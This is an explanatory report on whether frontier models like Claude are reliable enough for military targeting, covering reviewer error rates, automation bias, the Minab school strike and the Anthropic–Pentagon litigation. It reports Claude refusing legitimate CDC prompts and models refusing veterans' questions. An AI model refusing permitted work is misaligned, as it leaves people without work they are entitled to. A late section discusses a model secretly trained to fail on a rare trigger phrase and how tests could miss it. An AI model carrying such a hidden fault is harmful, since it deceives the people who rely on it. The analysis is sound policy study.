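But the chip manufacturer does supply a data sheet listing the temperatures and voltages at which the chip works. An engineer who wants to use the chip at higher temperatures knows that the manufacturer's results no longer apply. A developer that says it has never tested its model for a particular use gives a similar warning, though a far less precise one.

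The developer's knowledge can also make military tests much more effective. Suppose that the drone fails in 1% of attacks through smoke, and that smoke is present in 2% of attacks. The fault then causes failures in only 0.02% of all attacks, and 3,000 randomly chosen trials have a 45% chance of revealing it. If the developer warns that its model has trouble with smoke, 300 trials in smoke have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. The warning would matter even more in war, because an enemy who discovered the weakness could light fires to create smoke.

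Leaving everything to the military also assumes that the military will do the tests. The Department's evaluations of each new version of Claude are useful, but they don't test a weapon that uses the model. There are reasons to doubt that full weapons tests would follow every update: the independent test office has half its former staff, there is a 30-day target, and some project officials do not know whether anyone will monitor their systems.

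The two sides could divide the work without giving Anthropic a veto over operations. Before each release, Anthropic would tell the Department what had changed, which kinds of input the model handles badly, and which public images it may have seen in training. The Department would run the missions and report failures in a form that engineers with security clearances could study. Anthropic cannot see the Department's evaluation prompts, so if Claude mistook a tanker for a launcher during an evaluation, the people best able to find out why might never hear of it.

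## Whether human approval makes up for missing tests

Having a person confirm every attack could compensate for the lack of tests. Anthropic's restriction relies on this too, since it forbade lethal force "without human oversight" but let the Department use Claude to help officers find and rank targets. Human approval makes up for missing tests only to the extent that the officers catch Claude's mistakes. If they catch few, the missing tests matter almost as much as they would with no officer present.

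### Errors that get past the reviewer

Suppose that a model recommends targets and that 5% of its recommendations are wrong. Officers review each one and catch 80% of the errors. The share of recommendations that are undetected errors is

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01

or 1%. If time pressure means that they catch only 30% of the errors, the share becomes

0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.035

or 3.5%. The model has not changed, but three and a half times as many wrong targets get through.

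| Model's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Undetected errors per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 30% | 35 |
| 1% | 80% | 2 |
| 1% | none | 10 |

As the last row shows, a model that makes a fifth as many errors is no safer than the original if its reviewers stop checking. They may well check less carefully, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

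Reviewers would also struggle to make up for a poor model. If the model had a 5% error rate and officials required a rate of 0.1% for the drone above the trucks, reviewers would have to catch 98% of the model's errors.

Adding a second reviewer helps only with errors that a reviewer can see. Suppose that 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong, and that half of these errors are visible in the material under review while the other half come from a wrong entry in a database that everyone uses. A reviewer who catches 90% of the visible errors and none of the others leaves 2.75% of recommendations wrong. A second, equally good reviewer lowers this only to about 2.5%. Assuming that the two reviewers miss errors independently would wrongly predict about 1.5%.

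An army could plant false recommendations in an exercise and measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding a fictional weapon to the scanned image of a passenger's bag. If officers caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. The Department has not published a detection rate for officers who review targets recommended by AI.

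### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves. It causes people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine doesn't flag.

In the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they could see the correct readings on gauges they knew were always accurate. If reviewers likewise caught only 35% of a model's errors, the 5% error rate in the example would fall to about 3.3%, so the pessimistic case above is plausible. In a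 later experiment, the same researchers found that two-person crews did no better than individuals.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which rights groups filed in the Anthropic case in June, cites a more extreme result. In one study, 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated recommendations that they could have checked themselves. The groups took this figure from a magazine article, so it is weak evidence about any particular military system. Even if the figure is accurate, a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

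Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, and officers who identify aircraft for a living might behave differently. But the result is a reason to doubt that a short introductory AI course would make reviewers more careful.

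Language models may be harder to check than a warning light, because they can give a fluent argument for a wrong answer. An experiment with 758 business consultants included a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023). About 84% of the consultants who worked without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short training in how to use it.

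Doctors can also be misled by bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73%, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had completed a course on using AI. They still caught some of the errors, and a 12-point drop is a much smaller effect than 39 out of 40 people following bad advice.

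The share of errors that people catch evidently depends heavily on the task, the time available and what other information they have. None of these experiments involved officers approving strikes that a frontier model had recommended. Military reviewers have more training and know that lives depend on their decisions, but they may be tired, and refusing a target may mean arguing with a superior.

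### What is known of Claude's military uses

The military's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and intercepted signals, into one picture for commanders to act on. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders could then generate lists of targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

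The Department has confirmed using AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, but has been less open about which systems. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, referred in a March video to "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any. According to the rights groups' June brief, Anthropic's court filings refer to a senior US official who acknowledged that the Department had used Claude in active operations in Iran. The journalists Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and to speed up operations. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude had suggested and prioritised hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates.

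Axios reported in February that the Department had used Claude in January's American operation in Venezuela, but what Claude did there is not publicly known. Separately, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an Anthropic executive who questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation that the court does not name. The evidence does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality of the operation or something else. Amodei later told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

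| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Department used AI tools in the Iran war | Stated publicly by Cooper |
| It used Claude in operations in Iran | A US official's acknowledgement, cited in Anthropic's court filings |
| Claude helped to suggest and rank targets in Iran | News reports |
| The Department used Claude in the Venezuela operation | News reports, with no public account of its role |
| Claude played a part in the Minab school strike | Unknown |

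The military has been consistent in public about human approval. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) covered the video in which Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported that he said in April that humans were "always in the loop". No evidence has emerged that Claude attacked anything by itself. But Cooper's statements are about who decides, and an officer can make the final decision on every target without having time to check any of them.

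The Department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. Other companies' models have replaced them, and the people who review those models' output face the same difficulties.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some counts put the death toll as high as 175. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

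The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

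Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review a target before a crew launches a weapon, so several people could have caught the mistake. But the administration wanted an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

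The officials also blamed cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90% across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed the error.

It is unknown whether Claude had any part in this. Maven also contained other AI tools, and the false database entry was older than any of Anthropic's models. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was a human mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The later accounts also cite excessive reliance on AI as a cause. These explanations are compatible, because trusting software with a check it was never meant to do is a human mistake.

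As in the second-reviewer calculation above, adding more reviewers who consulted the same database would have done little good, but one person with a recent satellite image might have stopped the strike. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

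In an interview published in June, Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He said the use would not have violated the company's policies in any case, because "a human makes the final decision", and that the strike showed why this principle matters. The strike could equally show the principle's limits, because if the officials' account is right, people did make the final decision and none of the reviews caught the mistake.

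The investigators' report might show how much the officers relied on the software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had not released it by early December. Members of both houses of Congress have introduced bills to force its release.

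### The human rights groups' objection

In their brief of March 13, 2026, the four rights organisations argued that Anthropic's restriction overlooks the harm from supervised use. Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) summarises their argument that AI can cut the time between identifying a target and attacking it from days or weeks to seconds. At that speed, they argue, the people who approve attacks become "rubber stamps" for a tool that Anthropic considers unfit to decide whom to kill.

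The groups developed the argument with a fifth organisation in the June brief. Officers who stop to check the underlying data lose the speed that led the military to adopt the system, and the data may run to terabytes, which nobody can read during a battle. The groups therefore think that an army can gain this speed only by skipping checks that the law of war requires. They also cite a report that the American system writes its own legal justification for each strike it recommends. An officer who reads only that justification is relying on the system's own output to check its recommendation.

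Software can speed up targeting without shortening human review. For example, if staff need five hours to assemble the information on a target and one hour to review it, software that cuts the first step to five minutes reduces the total from six hours to 65 minutes and still leaves the full hour for review. Some of the saved time could even go into more careful review. Much of Maven's benefit comes from making information faster to assemble. According to Klare, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems with one.

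Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the project that produced Maven, told a workshop at Stanford University that ambitious officers may use extra time to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

#### The best reply to the groups

Amodei's defence is that military decision-makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times, and that someone has to be able to defend democracies against armies that use AI. The first point is more relevant to reliability. Armies bombed the wrong buildings long before language models existed, so the fair comparison is between officers with AI and the same officers without it. If officers choose a wrong target 3% of the time when working alone and 1% of the time when supervising a model, using the model would save lives.

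AI can also check people's work. After the strike on the school, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already found some anomalies. More than 200 groups and advocates have demanded a ban on all AI in targeting, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. Such a ban would presumably remove this check too.

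An approving officer can also refuse an obviously wrong attack and be held responsible in court, and a fully autonomous weapon has no such person. Even a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors prevents some deaths. So Anthropic could reasonably treat removing that person as a separate step that needs much stronger evidence.

This reply has merit, but it depends on error rates that nobody has published. If officers working alone get 3% of targets wrong, as assumed above, a model that still gets 3.5% wrong after human review would make things worse. The number of strikes matters too. An army that hits 1,300 targets with 3% of them wrong makes 39 mistakes, while one that uses AI to hit 13,000 with 1% wrong makes 130. The second army is more accurate but does more than three times as much accidental harm, unless the extra strikes shorten the war or the AI prevents mistakes of another kind.

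### Who tested target recommendation

Anthropic's "never tested" statement does not cover recommending targets to an officer, and whether anyone tested Claude for this is unclear.

The Department's evaluations of each new Claude model may well have included prompts about choosing targets, but the court's description of those evaluations doesn't mention any such prompts, and neither the evaluation prompts nor the results are public.

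Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. This is weak evidence about targeting errors, because customers can complain only about the mistakes they notice, and the dangerous ones are those the reviewer misses. Developers also don't hear from the victims of wrong strikes.

Testing Claude alone would not be enough, because the error rate that matters is that of the model, database, screen and officers working together. Only the Department, which supplies the data and the officers, could test the whole system.

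A useful test would run old cases with known answers through the complete system at wartime speed, with some entries deliberately out of date, and count how many wrong targets the officers approve. This would be much easier than testing a fully autonomous drone, because it needs no flights and the officers are already in place. The Department may have run such tests in secret, but if it had, it would probably have learned that some of its staff expected Maven to flag old information.

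### When approval becomes autonomy in practice

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Cooper called the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By April 6 they had struck 13,000 targets. Planners had chosen many of the targets before the war, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on each one. But the officials who investigated the school strike said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

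If 20 officers have 12 hours to check 1,000 targets, each target gets about 14 minutes of one officer's attention. If the software produces 5,000 targets, the same staff has less than three minutes for each. A model can easily lengthen the list, but every extra reviewer needs years of training. For comparison, the one remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed 125 eight-hour days to spend an hour on each of the first day's targets.

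Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israel's army had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants with a system called Lavender, which is not known to use a language model. According to his report, officers had found in a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, but they often spent only seconds on each name, sometimes checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this, saying its analysts examine each target independently. If Abraham is right, checking only a target's sex would have caught hardly any of the errors, and the approved list would have been about as inaccurate as the original.

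When reviewers catch none of a model's errors, the results are the same as those of an autonomous weapon with a short delay. The difference between a human-approved system and an autonomous one is therefore a matter of degree, and part of it can be measured. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of recommendations they reject. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewers reject 0.5% of its recommendations, they catch at most a tenth of its errors. A low rejection rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are missing errors, because the model may make very few, so someone still has to measure the model's error rate.

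Approval can also become vaguer without disappearing. An officer might approve trucks one at a time, then a list of 50, then every missile launcher that the drones find on a certain road in the next hour. The last is hard to distinguish from launching an autonomous weapon with a general instruction. Or the drone might attack unless the officer objects within ten seconds, so a distracted officer would approve the attack by default. Neither Anthropic's phrase "without human oversight" nor the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 specifies how much time or information the person must have.

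The information an officer sees can be as important as the time they have to review it. An officer watching live video of the trucks may notice that one is a fuel tanker. With only a map symbol labelled "launcher, 96%", the officer would have nothing to check the model's judgment against, even with an extra hour.

In a May 26 memo, Cooper told his commanders to take more care and called the protection of civilian life paramount, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Officers who take this seriously will catch more mistakes, as long as they have the time and an independent source to check against.

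## Arguments for and against reliance, and who should decide

Nobody has published the error rates needed to settle whether a frontier model is reliable enough to choose targets, with or without an officer checking. Even so, officials, engineers and developers have taken positions, and much of their disagreement is about who has to prove what and how much error is acceptable in war.

### Not yet, but perhaps later

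Amodei thinks today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons but that later ones may be. One argument for this position is that models have been changing too fast for any judgement of their reliability to be permanent. Claude's success rate on car insurance tasks rose from 8% to 66% within months, and few people in the field would be surprised by a similar jump in recognising vehicles.

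Amodei has not said what failure rate would be acceptable. This weakens the position, because Anthropic could hold it indefinitely or drop it as soon as a contract required it to.

Amodei's concerns also go beyond reliability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Judge Lin quoted, he called for guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Better test results would not remove that danger, because a government that wanted to use armed drones against its own people would prefer reliable ones.

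### Cummings's case against generative AI in any weapon

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former Navy fighter pilot, goes much further. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that governments should ban the use of generative AI, which includes models like Claude, to control, direct or guide any weapon, whether on board or remotely. She would ban it even as an assistant to a human operator.

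Her argument starts from four levels of reasoning that a machine needs as its situation becomes less certain:

- Skills, such as keeping a drone level in flight.
- Rules, such as staying inside an agreed area and photographing what is there.
- Knowledge, which means making a plan when no rule fits. In 2023 a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and the delay on the radio link kept its crew from stepping in.
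- Expertise, which means judging a case with no obvious answer. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi factory with a sign in English saying that it made baby milk. The United States said it made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target.

Older kinds of automation handle skills and rules well, which is why drones fly reliably. A weapon that chooses its own targets also needs knowledge and expertise, and Cummings thinks developers are using generative AI to supply them because it sounds as if it reasons. But generative AI sometimes makes things up, which adds uncertainty to the tasks that are already the most uncertain. Cummings does not think human supervision solves this, because a stream of false reports would overload operators and make them more likely to accept whatever the system recommends.

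Much of her evidence is out of date. She cites studies in which GPT-4 made a successful plan in about 12% of attempts and found a correct route in 10% to 15%, and hallucination rates of 33% to 79% for what were then OpenAI's latest models. Frontier models now do research mathematics, a subject she says generative AI struggles with, and the best of them give far fewer false answers. She also overstates the role of chance by writing that neural networks give a different output every time they run. Many image classifiers give the same answer to the same image, and a repeatable program can still be wrong every time.

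The stronger part of her argument concerns whether failures can be predicted, not how often they happen on average. Engineers can work around a fault if they know when it will appear. If a car's cameras misread shadows in tunnels, for example, the designers can brighten the headlights there. But nobody can yet predict when a language model will hallucinate. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are not consistently better at telling their successes from their failures, which suggests that this remains true even though failures have become rarer.

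Cummings relies heavily on self-driving cars, the nearest civilian case with public accident data. About 10% of their reported crashes happened because the car missed an object, and about twice as many because it braked for something that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. She concludes that AI which needs "human babysitters" on a city street should not control weapons in a war. Waymo's record since then is evidence against the general claim that neural networks cannot be trusted with lives. But it supports her view of how to make them trustworthy, because Waymo improved its cars through years of driving on real roads.

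Cummings admits that this leads to a dilemma. Generative AI is too unreliable to use in weapons without close supervision, but it probably cannot become reliable without exposure to real conditions. Drones had 30 years of military research before their first deployment, whereas generative AI had none. She proposes physical test ranges where weapons can safely encounter rare situations, and a national research programme on predicting hallucinations. In a later paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, she warns that relying only on simulation could lead to "catastrophic oversights".

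So her ban is a moratorium, and she is clearer than Amodei about what would end it. Its main drawback is its breadth, since it would forbid using a language model to assign interceptors to incoming missiles even if tests showed that the model did this better than the alternative.

### No worse than a human soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not get frightened, angry or tired, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

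One argument for reliance is that demanding near-perfection from a machine is dangerous, because if a drone would kill fewer civilians than the pilot it replaces, more civilians will die if it is forbidden. Comparing the machine with the human is right in principle, but it requires a human error rate, and there does not seem to be a usable one.

The data on human targeting errors are mostly counts of disasters. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. That share would have been lower if Iraqi forces had killed more Americans, and it does not measure how often soldiers who saw a vehicle misjudged whose it was. In August 2021, an American drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours and then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The case shows that people can make terrible mistakes even with plenty of time, but calculating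 an error rate also requires knowing how many times crews watched a car and judged it correctly.

The Department may have some of the missing data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that the Department compares Claude's answers with people's when it evaluates a new version. The court did not say what tasks the people did or how well they did them.

The case for reliance also depends on which people the machine is compared with. An infantryman at a checkpoint may have two seconds to decide and a torch to see by, while a team planning a strike may have days, satellite images and legal advice. A drone could easily be better than the infantryman and worse than the team. The fair comparison is with whoever would make the decision if the drone did not, though the drone's supporters will be tempted to compare it with the infantryman.

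Comparing the error rates of soldiers and drones would take less testing than one might expect. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 1% of realistic scenes and the drone does so in 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 4,700 decisions from soldiers and as many from the drone. A hundred soldiers could supply their share by judging 47 scenes each, if the scenes were varied and the soldiers' mistakes were not too closely related. If the drone's error rate were only 0.1%, about 1,100 decisions from each side would be enough.

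A model that performs as well as a soldier on average would still not be as safe, because copies of one model can all fall for the same disguise. The "no worse than a soldier" standard should therefore require trials in which a skilled team tries to fool both the model and soldiers.

### Narrow roles with hard limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would judge an autonomous weapon by where and how an army uses it. In 2021 it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It would permit others if armies limited the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, used the weapons only where there are no civilians, and kept a person able to intervene. Missile defence at sea comes close to meeting these conditions.

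Navies have decades of experience with such systems, and the record is good but not spotless, even at sea, which is about the simplest setting a weapon can have. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on one American ship fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese ship locked on to and shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The crew ejected and survived.

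How much of this experience transfers to a frontier model depends on where the safety came from. Suppose that one in five vehicles on the road below the drone is civilian and that the model mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The share of all vehicles that are civilian and wrongly marked for attack is

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002

or 0.2%. Now suppose that a gun guards a stretch of sea where one fast object in 10,000 is civilian, and that its software misjudges 20% of the civilian ones:

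0.0001 × 0.20 = 0.00002

or 0.002%. The gun makes this mistake a hundredth as often as the drone, although its software is 20 times worse at recognising civilians. Most of its safety comes from the empty sea. An army that took the gun's good record as evidence for autonomous weapons in general, and sent one to a busy road, would lose that protection.

*Hands on the Trigger*, by the policy group ARI, makes a similar distinction. It considers autonomy itself an old issue and sees the new danger in using modern AI in many more situations than earlier, more bounded systems faced.

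Engineers could still apply the same limits to a drone that runs on a frontier model, keeping it inside a fixed area for a fixed hour and using a simple program to block any shot outside them. But if the limits are tight enough to make the model's mistakes harmless, there is little reason to use a frontier model. Conventional algorithms assigned interceptors as well as GPT-4o-mini did. A general-purpose model is most useful for reading orders, weighing conflicting reports and coping with surprises, and an army most needs those abilities where the limits are loose.

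### When the enemy jams the link or moves faster

The argument from military necessity is that waiting for a person to decide can lose the battle. An enemy can make a remotely controlled drone useless by jamming its radio link, and a hypersonic missile may leave 90 seconds to respond, as in the scenario Michael put to Anthropic. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that armies should let AI work "without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts", a claim Cummings quotes and rejects. They added that human control is often "more nominal than real", and the evidence on hurried reviewers gives this some support.

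The military need for autonomy is real. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that Ukrainian drones able to steer themselves through jamming hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that a pilot steered all the way. Even the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which wants strict legal limits, accepts that military AI could help exhausted forces deter Russia.

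But the Ukrainian drones are a poor argument for using a frontier model. A pilot usually chooses the target, and a small vision program is enough to follow it for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the link.

The case for autonomy is strongest for a drone whose communications are jammed, but frontier models are badly suited to that use because they normally run in data centres, which the drone cannot reach. The small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop were slow and broke most of the legal constraints, though better hardware may change this.

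Speed is a better argument for machines in missile defence, where 90 seconds is too little time for a group of people to deliberate. Fast conventional software already does this work, so anyone who supports using a language model would have to show what it adds.

Needing a weapon urgently is also not evidence that it works, though it can justify accepting a higher failure rate, because having no weapon can do harm too. A country under attack might reasonably field a drone that errs in 2% of attacks, even if it would insist on 0.1% in peacetime. Its leaders would still need to know whether the actual rate was 2% or 20%.

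### The Department's argument that a restricted model is unreliable

The Department also appealed to reliability, but to support the opposite conclusion. It argued that a soldier who depends on Claude in a battle needs it to respond, so a model that might refuse or stop is unreliable however accurate its answers are.

Michael set out this case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, 2026, one business day after Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation. The memorandum was the only analysis behind the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company felt the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that the Department would be operating "a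 black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael listed four things that had raised the risk, none of them a technical fault in Claude: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked (by his account) for a role in approving operations, criticised the Department in the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation.

#### Refusals at the CDC

The closest thing to an actual failure came in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The government's lawyers referred to this episode repeatedly. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a commercial model's safeguards may react to the same words no matter who uses them.

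But the CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had added the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The episode is evidence that a model with the wrong safeguards can block legitimate work. It is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail a soldier, and no evidence that Anthropic would make it fail on purpose.

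#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model that the Department has deployed, that the model does not drift by itself, and that the ban on autonomous warfare was only a contract term. The government offered no evidence against any of this. In his first court declaration, on March 17, Michael still called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. By March 24 he was discussing only the risk from new versions.

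The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training it to fail. This worry is hard to dismiss because tests can miss a hidden fault. If the fault appeared only with a phrase that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 3,000 random prompts would have a 26% chance of including the phrase. Ordinary refusals are much easier to find, because a model that refused 1% of missions would almost certainly refuse at least once in 3,000 trials.

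But the same reasoning applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. That reasoning also works against the Department's wider aims. If officials cannot tell from testing whether a model will secretly refuse an order, they also cannot tell whether it will misidentify a bus, so accepting Michael's description of these models weakens the case for letting one fire without supervision.

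A more modest version of the Department's argument holds up. Claude's training does make it refuse some requests, other frontier models refused many of the questions that veterans wrote for them, and nobody has published a test of when Claude Gov would refuse during an attack. An army that cannot predict refusals has a good reason to test for them or to buy something else.

### What the courts decided

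In the March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin wrote that it was "not for this Court to answer in this litigation" whether the Department or a private company should decide what Claude is safe to do. Everyone agreed that the Department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. In August she ruled that the Department had gone much further by illegally punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, two days after his memorandum, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

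The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Department on September 25, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, while the law in Judge Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation under the broader law, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, but did not doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

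Katsas also wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that a supplier who enforces its limits openly and honestly is not the kind of risk the law covers (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

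According to ABC News, the majority thought that the built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. "Unreliable" here means that the model might not be available for a task the Department wants done, whereas Anthropic used the word to mean that the model might do the task badly. A model could be unreliable in one sense but not the other. For example, it might never refuse an order to fire but often hit the wrong target.

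The majority's reading is also very broad. National Law Review notes that it could cover any software company able to cut off a customer for not paying. The reading gives the defence secretary wide power to exclude a supplier, but it is not evidence of how often Claude would choose the wrong target. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas found that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. That settles who may weigh the risks when the Department buys AI, but neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

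### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. This would have been a strong reply if those companies had tested their models for use in weapons and found them reliable.

OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic and published part of the text. The terms that Google and xAI accepted are known mainly from press reports, Google's from The Information and xAI's from Axios.

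| Developer | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Developer's own weapons tests cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed restrictions | Forbidden without human oversight | None, and it says so |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | The model may not direct them independently where law or Department policy requires human control | None |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations | None |
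| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit made public | None |

OpenAI's terms come closest to mentioning evidence. They repeat Directive 3000.09's requirement that autonomous weapons be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment. But those tests are the Department's and would happen later, if at all. The ban on directing weapons independently also depends on Department policy, which permits autonomous weapons after senior review and which Hegseth has been ordered to update, so the ban may not prevent anything the Department wants to do.

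OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep control of its own safety software. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access is a technical barrier, which gives more assurance than a promise, but a model in a data centre could still control a drone over a working radio link. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety layer OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater", though he is not a neutral judge, because his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the contract.

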